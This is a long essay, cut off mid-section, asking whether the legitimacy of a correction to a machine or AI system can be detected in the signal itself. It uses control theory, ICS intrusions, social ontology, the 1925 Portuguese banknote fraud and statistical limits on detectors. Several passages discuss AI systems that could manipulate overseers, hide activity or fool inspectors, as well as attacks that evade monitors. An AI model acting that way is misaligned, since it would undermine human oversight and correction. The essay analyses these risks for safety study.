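# Whether the Legitimacy of a Correction Can Be Detected in the Signal That Carries It

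## The question and the terms it needs

Many machines hold a quantity steady or pursue a goal without constant human control, and nearly all of them accept inputs that change what they do. A thermostat accepts a new temperature, a factory controller accepts a new production level, and an AI system accepts an instruction to drop a task or shut down. Designers want such machines to obey only the people entitled to give orders. Whether a machine could identify an entitled order by examining the incoming signal is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, since entitlement may be a fact about people and their rules that does not affect the voltage in a wire. The question matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because some researchers in the field have proposed building powerful systems that have no information about people.

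### From 100 units to 60

Suppose a controller is holding a chemical plant at 100 units of output when an input arrives and output drops to 60. The engineer in charge may have typed in the new level. An intruder may have typed the same number at the engineer's workstation. Or a part may have failed without anyone ordering a change.

It is less obvious how a failed part could look like an order. A feedback controller acts on the error, e = r − y, where r is the set point (the level that operators ask for) and y is the output as the sensor reports it. If the true output is z and the sensor reads n units too high, then y = z + n, and so

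e = r − z − n.

At the start r and z are both 100, and n and the error are both 0. If the engineer lowers the set point to 60, the error becomes 60 − 100 = −40. If the sensor instead starts to read 40 units too high, the error becomes 100 − 140 = −40. In either case, a typical controller cuts output until the error returns to zero, which happens when z reaches 60. In the general equations in Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 3* (2019), from a course at Lund University in Sweden, a set-point change and a sensor error act on the output through the same expression with opposite signs, provided the controller does not filter the set point separately. The plant therefore follows the same curve down to 60 in both cases. Steven Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) likewise states that a biased sensor produces a response equivalent to the response to a changed reference signal.

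This assumes that the controller receives only the error, as in disk drives and atomic force microscopes. Many other controllers receive the set point and the measurement on separate wires, so the two cases produce different inputs, either a 60 on the set-point wire or a 140 on the measurement wire. Separate wires do not help distinguish the intruder from the engineer, because both send a 60 on the set-point wire, and a fault in that wire could also produce a 60.

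Real intruders work this way. In 2026, US agencies warned that a group linked to Iran was reaching plant controllers through Studio 5000 Logix Designer, a widely used engineering program, without needing a previously unknown software flaw (Jacobs, *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*). In 2025, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam through the dam's own remote-control system (Fortune, 2026). The valve stayed open for around four hours without endangering the area, SecurityWeek reported.

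Sometimes nobody can determine afterwards what kind of event occurred. On 5 February 2021, the set point for lye, a caustic chemical, at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 parts per million to about 11,000. An employee saw the change on the screen and reversed it. *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributed the change to "unidentified cyber actors" but also recorded that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. An Idaho National Laboratory case study for the CyOTE programme treats the event as an adversary's attack. Two years later, CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* quoted the former city manager, who thought the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it by banging on the keyboard. Water-ISAC, a body that shares security information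 among water utilities, had suggested that an authorized user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left the old zeros in place. The CyOTE figure of 11,100 is exactly what "111" followed by the two zeros of "100" would give, which is suggestive but not proof. The number fits all of these accounts. Investigators could not choose between them even with witnesses and a whole computer system to examine, and the pump controller had only the number.

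### Signals, corrections and the properties they have

A *signal* is the physical event that reaches the machine, such as a voltage rising on a wire. A *correction* is an input someone gives in order to change what the machine does or aims at. The engineer's 60 is a correction, and so is an order to stop. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that designers build the machine to cancel or work around, such as a drop in steam pressure that the controller offsets by opening a valve.

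A good controller gives way to corrections and resists disturbances, but the two can be physically identical. The same small turn of a valve is a disturbance if the controller's job is to hold the flow steady whatever happens, and a correction if an operator makes it to override the controller.

An order has *validity* if someone issued it as the governing rules require, as when plant procedure requires the engineer to enter the 60 and a supervisor to countersign it, and both do so. It has *legitimacy* if it comes from someone entitled to give it, in a way that the entitlement covers. Legitimacy is the wider notion because the rules, or someone's use of them, may be unjustified. For example, if a manager follows every step of the procedure in order to create a shortage of a medicine and raise its price, the order is valid, but few would call it legitimate.

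An *intrinsic property* is one that a thing has regardless of what else exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example and contrasts it with weight, which depends on the gravity acting on the thing. A *relational property* belongs to a thing through its history or its ties to other things. For example, a bicycle is stolen because of how it left its owner, and inspecting the frame would not reveal that. Philosophers disagree about how to draw this line precisely, but the simple cases are clear. The frequency of a radio burst is intrinsic to it. Whether the burst came from the engineer is relational, and so is whether it came from an engineer the company had put in charge.

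### Three senses of "legitimate"

Writing about the US Supreme Court in *Author's Response*, Fallon (2020) distinguishes legal, moral and sociological legitimacy. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria, which for an order in a plant means validity under the plant's rules and the law behind them. Moral legitimacy is the power to change what people are morally bound to do; a ruling that has it deserves respect even from those who think it mistaken. A regime has sociological legitimacy to the extent that people think it deserves respect, whether or not they are right. Fallon's example is Nazi Germany in the 1930s, which may have had a good deal of sociological legitimacy but had no moral legitimacy.

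At the plant, any of the three can be present when another is missing. If the company dismisses the engineer in the morning and the afternoon shift carries out his order because it hasn't heard about the dismissal, the order is believed but invalid. The manager's medicine order is valid but unjustified. A cleaner who notices a leak and lowers the output to 60 may be morally justified, even though no rule gives the cleaner the right to touch the panel.

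The sociologist Max Weber used legitimacy in the belief sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he took a regime's legitimacy to consist in its participants' faith in it, whether from tradition, a ruler's charisma or trust in legality. Critics such as David Beetham reply that legitimacy depends on whether people's beliefs could justify a power, not on whether they believe it is legitimate. Many philosophers also distinguish effective authority, which claims a right to rule and gets enough people to go along, from legitimate authority, which has that right. The controller's response to a command is evidence of effective power at most, since it goes down to 60 for the intruder just as it does for the engineer.

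Priel argues in *The Place of Legitimacy in Legal Theory* that debates in legal philosophy become intelligible only when we distinguish validity from legitimacy. Similar distinctions are useful for machines, because a machine would need to do a different task for each sense. To find out what the staff believe, it would have to know something about their minds. To assess moral justification, it would have to weigh reasons on which people themselves disagree. Validity looks more tractable, since designers can write rules and lists of office holders into a table, although somebody has to keep the table accurate.

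### Systems built without knowledge of people

Large language models learn a great deal about people from the human-written text they are trained on. In a *human-ignorant design*, by contrast, the builders deliberately leave out any model of people, their minds or their institutions. The best-known case for moving in this direction is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant. They asked the field to put more effort into approaches that work without human models, by which they meant both models of what people value and imitations of how people think.

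Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument concerns checking an AI system's work. Suppose engineers ask a system to design a city's transit network, try it on invented cities first, and find that the designs look good. The inspectors can only go by what they approve on inspection, which is different from what people would want on reflection. If the system has learned to predict approval, it may have fitted its designs to that approval, and looking good is then weak evidence that a network is good. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about what convinces inspectors. They express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They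 compare a pupil who studies past papers with one who studies the subject.

Even if a system has no model of human approval, engineers who reject every version whose designs look flawed, and then rebuild, will drift towards systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be much weaker than the pressure inside a system that consults such a model as it works.

Their other main worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can more easily hide its activity, find loopholes they will miss and persuade them. A programming error could also flip the sign of the objective, so that the system pursues the reverse of what its builders intended. The result is likely to be worse if the objective encodes human preferences than if it encodes something abstract, such as solving puzzles. They also mention that a detailed enough simulation of a person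 might be able to suffer.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an earlier version of the idea, an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental life. The proposal shares with Kumar and Garrabrant's the aims of preventing the AI from deceiving or manipulating its programmers and from simulating minds that suffer. It adds two more aims, making it harder for the AI to improve itself and keeping it from reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences. The genie may hold crude models of people, so ignorance of people is evidently a matter of degree.

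Both proposals have drawbacks. Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital page, doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that doing so would help much, because an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people probably has a deep flaw that will show up elsewhere. Kumar and Garrabrant call their own arguments indecisive and concede that a transit system is hard even to specify without modelling the people it serves. The narrower idea that limiting what a system knows may make it safer is still current. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) defends restricting knowledge and permitted actions rather than intelligence, though he does not focus on human models.

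A human-ignorant system would still need correcting, and on Arbital's account it would need most of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction without resisting it. But it can't judge an order the way people usually do. When the 60 arrives, a human operator can telephone the engineer, or wonder why anybody would want less output on a busy night. At Oldsmar, an employee noticed a remote login about five hours before the lye setting changed, but thought nothing of it because colleagues often logged in remotely. That was an inference about people, whether or not it was sound. A human-ignorant controller can't make such an inference, or ask who sent a signal or why, because it has no notion of a sender. Its builders could give it one, but any knowledge about people that helps it judge an order also removes some of the ignorance that was supposed to make it safe.

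### Two positions that can both be true

On one view, looking for legitimacy in the signal is hopeless. Legitimacy is either a normative fact, about what someone has a right to do, or an institutional one, which holds only because people accept certain rules, and neither kind of fact has a physical signature. Fallon, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, traces law itself to acceptance. British statutes ceased to be law in the thirteen American colonies once people there stopped accepting them as law, without any change in their wording. For John Locke, authority was legitimate only if it had passed to the ruler through consent, so legitimacy depends on history. Suppose the company withdraws the plant engineer's authority at noon, and she sends the same order from the same keyboard a minute before and a minute after. The two signals are alike but only the earlier order is legitimate,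 so a test that examines only the signal must get one of them wrong.

Defenders of the other view can accept that argument and point out that machines already respond to a kind of legitimacy. A ticket barrier has no concept of a fare or a passenger. It reads a magnetic stripe and opens, and most of the people who go through have paid. The barrier can't observe a past payment, but by convention the stripe stands in for it. A controller with a separate set-point input relies on a similar convention, since it treats whatever arrives there as an order. Designers can go further and reserve a pattern, a line or a secret key for corrections, or supply a list of permitted senders that somebody updates at noon. The machine then only makes comparisons and doesn't need to represent anyone's mind.

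These views do not conflict, because one is about what legitimacy consists in and the other is about what can serve as a proxy for it. If locks and guards keep strangers away from the set-point line, so that 999 of every 1,000 orders on it come from the engineer acting within her authority, a controller that obeys the line will be right 999 times in 1,000. If an intruder found a way in, that figure might fall to 500, even though neither the controller nor the look of the signals had changed. The reliability of obeying the line therefore depends on how well the line is protected.

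How far a stand-in for legitimacy can fall short depends on what "legitimate" means. A company could write its rules so that any order entered at a certain panel with a certain key counts as valid. Passing the check would then be the same as being valid, so the controller would detect validity itself. Few companies would want that rule, because it would make orders from a thief with the key valid. The rule also would not settle whether an order is morally justified, because a company cannot make an order justified by choosing the panel where it is entered.

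## Whether anything in the signal itself could make it legitimate

The case of the engineer who loses her authority at noon supports a general argument about signals:

1. Two signals can be physically identical although only one of them is legitimate.
2. Physically identical things have all the same intrinsic properties.
3. So legitimacy is not an intrinsic property of a signal.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or step 2.

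### Testing the argument

No two real signals match exactly, which might seem to be a problem for step 1. A wire at 6.00 volts in the morning may be at 6.01 in the afternoon, and a good enough meter would register the difference. Whether such differences ever reveal the sender is a statistical question about particular equipment. But they don't put legitimacy into the signal, because the argument also works with a single signal. Suppose the company's directors, meeting 300 kilometres from the plant, vote to dismiss the engineer with immediate effect, and her 60 reaches the controller half a millisecond later. Light needs a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, and no physical influence travels faster, so the vote cannot have affected the signal. If one director had changed his mind at the last moment and saved her job, the voltage would have been the same to any number of decimal places,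 but the order would have been legitimate.

The company could avoid this case by ruling that a dismissal takes effect only when the engineer reads the letter. But her reading, like the vote, happens outside the wire, and she could still type 60 afterward.

Someone could also reasonably classify an order and a forgery of it as different things because they have different origins, just as a perfect copy of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer. But origin is a relation between a signal and its source, and the controller receives only the voltage, so this difference is not in the signal itself.

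Step 1 does not require every illegitimate order to have an identical legitimate counterpart. Perhaps nobody was entitled to ask for 11,000 parts per million of lye at Oldsmar. If so, a pump controller could have rejected every such order based on the number alone. But the orders would still be illegitimate because of what that much lye does to people who drink the water, not because of anything in the number itself.

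Step 2 is close to a definition. The philosopher David Lewis explained intrinsic properties as those that never differ between perfect duplicates. Physical duplicates could differ intrinsically only in some quality that physics leaves out. Someone who believes that a priest's blessing leaves a non-physical holiness in water believes in such a quality, and might suppose that authority does something similar to an order. The argument does not refute that belief, but a machine could not use the extra quality, because a meter works by physical interaction and two physically identical signals affect it in the same way.

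The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because some relational properties, such as weight, are easy to detect. A bathroom scale works because the Earth pulls on the person standing on it. A relational property can be detected at a given place only if the other end of the relation makes a difference there, and the directors' vote makes no difference at the wire.

Sunburn falls somewhere between the two. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined two people whose skin is in exactly the same condition, although the sun burned only one of them. Only that person is sunburnt, because a sunburn is by definition a burn caused by the sun. A doctor who examined only their skin could not tell the two apart, but she could still diagnose sunburn and usually be right, since the sun causes most burns of that sort. Davidson argued that thoughts are similar. What makes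 a thought the thought it is can depend on things outside the head, even though the thought is in the head, just as a sunburn is a condition of the skin. In the same way, the engineer's order is an event in the wire, but whether it is authorized depends on something outside the wire.

### Brute facts and what they count as

The sun burns skin whether or not anyone has rules about it, whereas an order depends on rules as well as causes. *On Brute Facts* (1958), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, examines this kind of dependence. In her example, she orders potatoes, the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and so she owes him money. In ordinary circumstances, the ordering and the delivery amount to owing, and the debt is not a further event. If the same people did and said the same things for an amateur film, nobody would owe anything.

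Anscombe called the delivery a "brute" fact relative to the debt. The delivery is not brute relative to a plainer fact, such as that a man left a sack at the door, because it too depends on circumstances. At the plant, the engineer enters a 60 by pressing two keys, and she orders a cut in output by entering the 60. If she is only showing a trainee how the screen works and has forgotten that the panel is live, she still enters the 60 but orders nothing. Anscombe also argued that nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that would cancel a debt, because people can always imagine another. A machine that judged orders by checking a list of exceptions would have the same problem.

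In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, John Searle based a theory of institutions on a related distinction between brute facts, which exist independently of human beings, and institutional facts, which exist because people collectively accept that "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper with green printing (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in a bank in Miami (C). Smit, Buekens and du Plessis explain in *What is Money?* that Searle distinguishes rules that regulate something people could do anyway, such as a speed limit, from constitutive rules, which make a new kind of action possible. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in C".

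At the plant, X is the 60 on the set-point line, Y is an authorized order to cut output, and C includes the fact that the engineer currently holds the job. A meter on the line can register X but not C, which depends on what has happened in offices and what people accept.

Searle gives the example of a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall decays to a line of stones, and the neighbours go on treating the stones as the boundary. The wall kept strangers out by being hard to climb, but the stones do so only because people recognize them as a boundary. A geologist could examine every stone without finding anything that makes it part of a boundary. A machine is in one respect worse placed than the neighbours. The stones stop keeping anyone out if the neighbours stop recognizing them, but a 60 lowers the output whether or not anyone would recognize it as authorized, because the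 effect depends on wiring.

### The Portuguese banknotes of 1925

Near-duplicates that differ in legitimacy also exist outside thought experiments. In 1925 a printing firm made hundreds of thousands of unauthorized Portuguese banknotes using the plates for the real ones.

Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman, planned the scheme in prison in 1924. Only the Bank of Portugal had the right to issue notes in mainland Portugal, and Reis had noticed that none of its departments was responsible for catching duplicated serial numbers (Wigan, 2004, *The Effects Of The 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*). He forged contracts in which the bank appeared to authorize a secret issue of notes to finance the colony of Angola. An associate, Karel Marang, took the contracts to Waterlow & Sons, the London firm that had printed the bank's 500-escudo notes bearing a portrait of Vasco da Gama.

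The firm's chairman, Sir William Waterlow, asked for the bank's express permission to use its plates, but he let Marang deliver the request, and Marang came back with a letter that Reis had forged. Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, an article in an auction house's magazine, adds that the firm's own representative in Lisbon repeatedly warned that the plan was illegal. Sir William also wrote to the bank directly, but the letter never reached it. Waterlow printed 200,000 notes and then another 380,000.

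Experts could not distinguish these 580,000 notes from genuine ones because almost everything an expert would examine was the same. *A Colossal Fraud* (1939), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post, explains that the firm had used the same plates, paper of the same quality, and serial numbers already on genuine notes. Reis had worked out the bank's numbering by studying notes in circulation. Because he made some mistakes, 90,000 notes from the first order had numbers that matched no genuine note, so he held them back. Wigan reports that when a suspicious bank manager sent one of the circulating notes to the Bank of Portugal, the bank replied that the note was perfectly good.

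The scheme failed because people compared banknotes. In late November 1925 a teller at a firm of money-changers in Porto became suspicious of brand-new notes that were out of numerical order. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, a team led by the bank's governor went through the stocks held in Porto and found four pairs of notes with the same number. At least one note in each pair had to be spurious, but no one could tell from the number which it was.

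The bank then called in every Vasco da Gama note, authorized or not, and exchanged it for other currency. According to Spink, it had redeemed 715,577 notes by 16 December, though it had issued only 600,000 of that design. The bank could therefore work out that at least 115,577 were unauthorized without identifying any individual bad note. The final count of unauthorized notes was 209,718.

The two printings probably differed slightly, since Waterlow's experts travelled to Lisbon and helped the bank separate good notes from bad. But that difference did not make the notes bad. If the bank had ordered the second printing itself, the same notes would have been good money. The difference was also useful as a test only once someone knew, from the history of the orders, which printing was unauthorized.

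The bank sued Waterlow, and the case reached the House of Lords, then the highest British court. The firm no longer disputed that it had broken its contract, so the main question was how much the bank had lost. Waterlow argued that the bank had lost little more than the cost of paper and ink, because nobody could exchange escudo notes for gold and the bank could cheaply print the notes it used to replace the bad ones. In 1932 the Lords rejected this argument by three votes to two. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, the majority reasoned that a bank takes on a liability equal to a note's face value when it issues the note, and that Waterlow's breach had forced the bank to take on such liabilities for nothing in return. The two dissenting judges would have awarded only the printing costs of £8,922.

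The majority awarded £610,392, which was a total loss of £1,098,822 less £488,430 recovered from the conspirators. The summary puts the number of forged notes at 207,706, which does not fit that total. The higher count of 209,718 does, at the rate of 96 escudos to the pound given in *A Colossal Fraud* and with the £6,541 that the majority allowed for printing:

(209,718 × 500) / 96 + 6,541 = 1,098,822.

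The same calculation with 207,706 notes gives about £1,088,343, so the summary's count is probably a mistake. Wigan's lower figure of £1,007,963 for the money put into circulation comes from a round 200,000 notes and a rate of 99.21.

The judges disagreed about whether issuing a note costs a bank the note's face value, and examining the paper could not have settled the question. The Lords did not accept the bank's further claim that notes still in its vault already had their face value. A note gains that value when the bank issues it, and issuing it does not alter the paper.

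### Entitlements with nothing to examine

Each of Reis's notes was a physical object that an expert could hold up to the light. Barry Smith, a philosopher who works on social objects, argues that many institutional facts have no such object behind them. In Smith and Searle's exchange, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), his example is money in a bank account. Searle had suggested that a blip on a computer disk could count as money. Smith replies that the blip is only a record of the money, and that nobody can buy anything with it. A debt can exist without any written record, and destroying the memories of it would not cancel it. The border of Colorado is a mathematical line, and no row of stones or strip of paint counts as the border.

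This objection to Searle's formula also weakens the case that legitimacy can be detected physically. The pulse in the wire is the physical bearer of the engineer's order, but her authority to give that order may have no physical bearer. If a manager appointed her in conversation years ago and nobody wrote it down, she may still be in charge, even though there is no object to test.

Smith also distinguishes counting as something from being it. If a forger floods Albania with fake dollars and everyone there accepts them, they count as dollars in Albania but are not dollars. In another of his examples, a man murders the owner of a house, hides the body and alters the land records, and everyone then wrongly believes that he owns the house. Reis's notes are a real example. People in Portugal accepted them for about ten months, and the Bank of Portugal once did too, so a test that measured acceptance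 perfectly would have classed them as genuine.

According to the abstract of the exchange, Searle mainly answers that some of these problems call for legal or political solutions rather than a better theory of what social objects are. That seems right for disputed property, where a court can decide. His answer is less helpful for explaining what the money in an undisputed bank account consists of.

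### Incentives and functions

Smit and colleagues think institutional facts are less mysterious than Searle makes them. They propose to replace "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". A traffic light, for example, is an object that the law gives drivers a reason to stop at when it is red. They also imagine two castaways who each threaten to beat the other up if he enters the wrong half of the island. If both threats are credible, the island has a border, even though the two men have not jointly accepted anything. On this view, institutional facts are natural facts about objects, actions and incentives. Since the view explains the same things as Searle's with fewer kinds of fact, they conclude it is more likely to be true.

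If they are right, an instrument might be able to detect legitimacy by detecting incentives, but it would have to find out what people believe and want. The line dividing Alex and Bob's island runs between two rocks. Their quarrel leaves the rocks unchanged but changes what each man expects the other to do. Smit and colleagues count only incentives that come from intentional human action or belief, so on their account a falling rock cannot incentivize anyone. They also accept that talk of incentives makes sense only where talk of beliefs and desires does.

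It would also not detect legitimacy. Smit and colleagues say that the incentives that sustain a border can be morally legitimate or illegitimate, and it is a border either way. An intruder who has frightened the night shift into leaving his 60 in place has given them a strong incentive to treat it as an order. The theory explains why the staff treat his 60 as an order, but he still has no right to give it. Smit and colleagues also don't claim to have reduced rights and duties in general, since they leave promises and obligations for later work.

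The philosopher Francesco Guala uses game theory to defend a related view in *Understanding Institutions* (2016). He holds that an institution is a set of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. Suppose two groups of herders would rather share the land than fight over it. If each expects the other to stay on its own side of a river, neither gains by crossing. The rule "this bank is ours" sums up this stable pattern of behaviour, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Guala also classifies institutions by their function, or the kind of problem they solve, so money is roughly whatever solves the problem of exchange.

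By that standard Reis's notes worked well, since they bought foreign currency, property and shares in the Bank of Portugal itself. A functional account can include both that the notes worked as money until December 1925 and that the bank had never authorized them, but these are separate facts, and only the first is about function.

These theories have a better chance of explaining validity than legitimacy as a whole. If the plant's rules are a pattern of behaviour, such as who gets dismissed for touching the panel and whose orders the staff carry out, then an observer who watched the company for long enough could learn which orders are valid. The evidence would be physical in the sense that people's movements and speech are physical. But the observer would get it by watching the staff and would not need to examine the wire.

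### Fixed by the whole world, though not by the signal

A physicalist, who holds that everything there is depends on the physical, can accept all of this and still insist that legitimacy is a physical matter in the end. It helps to write the claim out. Let *w* be the complete physical history of the world, s(*w*) the signal that reaches the controller in that history, and L(*w*) the legitimacy of the order, 1 if it is legitimate and 0 if not. The identical-signals argument establishes that there are histories *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which

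s(*w*₁) = s(*w*₂) but L(*w*₁) ≠ L(*w*₂).

A detector that takes only s as its input is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. L can still be a function of *w*. Philosophers call that kind of dependence supervenience. Legitimacy supervenes on the physical if any two physically identical histories must also have the same legitimacy.

The claim is plausible. In every example so far, the legitimate and illegitimate cases differ physically somewhere outside the signal. The directors raised their hands or kept them down. The ink on the letter to Waterlow came from Reis's pen and not the governor's. If two worlds matched particle for particle through all of history, the same people would have made the same appointments under the same rules in both. Most moral philosophers accept a similar claim about moral legitimacy, that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Even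 with a complete physical description, though, someone would still have to work out which moral principle is correct.

A detector built on the physicalist's claim would need to measure enough of *w* to separate the legitimate cases from the rest. For the 60 at the plant, it would have to trace the pulse back to a keyboard and identify who typed it. Then it would have to find the event that put this person in charge, which might be sounds in a meeting room or ink on a page. The sounds or ink amount to an appointment only under the company's rules and the law behind them, so the detector would also have to measure whatever makes these the rules, including how a large number of people would react if somebody broke them. Finally, it would have to rule out a dismissal, a threat, a training exercise and the rest of Anscombe's endless list.

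Entitlement depends on history, but an instrument can measure only the traces that remain, and some may have been lost. In Smith and Searle's exchange, Smith cites land registers in East Germany, where officials blacked out the old titles or removed the pages between 1945 and 1949. He also imagines a family that acquires a painting in Amsterdam and owns it for 90 years without a document to prove it, until a ten-year investigation establishes the claim. The family would still have owned the painting if the investigators had found nothing. So the past can determine who is entitled even when the society's present physical state no longer does.

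Even if all the traces survive, the detector still has to sort them, and there is no convenient way to do so by their physical features. A company can appoint an engineer by a signature, a nod or an email in Portuguese, and these share no physical feature that an actor's signature, nod or email lacks. The detector could not rely on a table listing the right answer for every physical arrangement, because only 300 yes-or-no features would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would have to generalize from a manageable number of cases, which means grouping events that differ physically but mean the same thing to the people involved.

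The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point in *True Believers* (1981). He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares in General Motors. Dennett argued that the Martians miss a real pattern in the world if they don't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A detector for legitimate orders would have to find patterns of that kind.

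Its builders might try to avoid this by giving it variables only for sounds and movements, and none called "intention" or "consent". But if those variables reliably separated threats from jokes and appointments from rehearsals, even in cases the builders had not foreseen, they would contain much of what a model of people contains. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation would still apply, whatever the variables were called, because a system that can identify what will pass for consent has some information about how to obtain it. The other possibility is that people do the measuring themselves and give the machine only the result, such as a name on a list.

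## What measuring a signal can reveal about its source

A signal with no intrinsic mark of legitimacy may still carry evidence about who sent it. If the plant's engineers send most of their orders by day and intruders send most of theirs at night, a controller that accepts only daytime orders will make fewer mistakes than one that accepts everything. Statisticians can calculate the highest accuracy such a rule could achieve, whatever features of the signal it uses.

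### The limit on any acceptance rule

Let P(x) be the probability that a legitimate signal takes the form x, and let Q(x) be the probability that an illegitimate signal does. The form x can include everything the receiver measures, such as the waveform, the content and the time of arrival. An acceptance rule f accepts a signal of form x with probability f(x), so it accepts legitimate signals at the rate Σ f(x)P(x) and illegitimate ones at the rate Σ f(x)Q(x).

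The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of signals A. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, defines it in a form that, for separate possible signals, amounts to

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if no signal could come from both. The gap between the two acceptance rates is

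Σ f(x)P(x) − Σ f(x)Q(x) = Σ f(x)[P(x) − Q(x)].

Signals for which P(x) is less than Q(x) can only lower this sum, so leaving them out cannot reduce it. For the remaining signals, f(x) is at most 1. The gap is therefore at most the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the signals for which P(x) is at least Q(x), which equals TV(P, Q). *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) gives this proof and shows that accepting x exactly when P(x) is at least Q(x) reaches this limit.

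Suppose engineers send 90% of their orders by day and intruders send 40%. The total variation distance between the two is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A rule that accepts only daytime orders lets in 90% of the legitimate orders and 40% of the others, and no rule based only on day and night can produce a gap larger than these 50 percentage points. If the intruders switch to sending 90% of their orders by day, the distance drops to 0 and the same rule accepts 90% of both kinds. Every other such rule would also accept both kinds equally often, so whether an order arrived by day or night would no longer help identify who sent it.

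When the two kinds of signal are equally common, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), which is 25% in the first version of the example. Schnell derives this formula in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) for programs that try to detect AI-written text. He stresses that the overlap between the distributions is a property of the evidence. A better algorithm can therefore get closer to the minimum error, but changing that minimum requires different evidence.

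More evidence of the same kind sometimes helps. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) includes a proof for n independent samples from the same kind of source. If the distance for one sample is δ, a simple counting test has error rates of at most exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, both error rates are below 1%. But more samples don't help if δ is 0, and a controller usually has to act on a single signal.

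### False alarms when intrusions are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of illegitimate signals and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. It accepts the two kinds at rates of 5% and 95%, so the total variation distance must be at least 0.9. These are favourable conditions. Now let the plant receive 1,000 signals, of which 10 are illegitimate. On average the detector flags 9.5 of those 10 and 49.5 of the other 990. The share of flagged signals that are illegitimate is

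9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 0.16.

Schnell gets the same 16% for the share of correct flags from a detector of AI-written essays when 1% of the essays come from AI. If half the essays did, 95% of the flags would be correct. A designer who tests a detector on equal numbers of both kinds could therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags will be correct in use.

A controller that refused every flagged signal would block about 50 real corrections to stop 9 or 10 intrusions, and one of the 50 might be an emergency stop. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%, without the detector missing more intrusions, for even half of the flags to be right.

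The calculation also treats legitimate senders as a single group. A plant may have several engineers, one of whom works nights and types quickly, much as an intruder might. Garland analyses this problem for universities, where an examiner rarely knows how each student normally writes. Let δ* be the total variation distance between illegitimate signals and those of the legitimate sender who most resembles them. If a detector may wrongly flag at most a fraction α of each legitimate sender's signals, it can catch at most α + δ* of the illegitimate ones. This is the total variation limit applied to the sender who most resembles an intruder. With α at 1% and δ* at 0.05, the detector catches at most 6%. Garland chose those values for illustration, but the bound means that a detector with a good average record can be nearly useless when the limit on false flags applies to each sender separately.

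### Habits that an imitator can copy

Engineers can train a detector on past orders without knowing P or Q exactly. It may do well, because legitimate corrections tend to share patterns of timing, wording and waveform. These patterns correlate with legitimacy, but they don't make an order legitimate. The engineer who usually sends orders at 10 a.m. is still entitled to send one at 3 a.m., and an intruder doesn't gain that entitlement by waiting until 10 a.m.

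Schnell describes an experiment that separated AI authorship, the property people cared about, from one of its correlates. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the reported rate fell to 11.6%, so the essays were less likely to be flagged after AI had edited them. The likely reason is that several detectors relied on how predictable the words were, and careful writing in a second language tends to be predictable, as machine text does.

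A correlation of this kind can last for years if nobody has a reason to break it, but intruders have a reason once the detector controls a valve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls the detection of AI text a "transient phenomenon", effective only until the text generator comes close enough to human writing. How long a detector stays effective depends on the feature it measures. An intruder can easily transmit during office hours, but may find it hard to reproduce the small distortions that a particular radio adds to its waveform.

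### Attacks that leave the readings unchanged

Instead of examining the order, a monitor can watch the plant for behaviour that its normal operation doesn't explain. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what such a monitor must miss even if it has a perfect model of the plant. Their equations are

E ẋ(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)
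y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t).

Here x is the state of the plant, such as the level in each tank, ẋ is its rate of change, and y contains the sensor readings. The term u represents all unknown inputs, which can alter the plant through B or the readings through D. The monitor has the matrices E, A and C, which describe the plant and its sensors.

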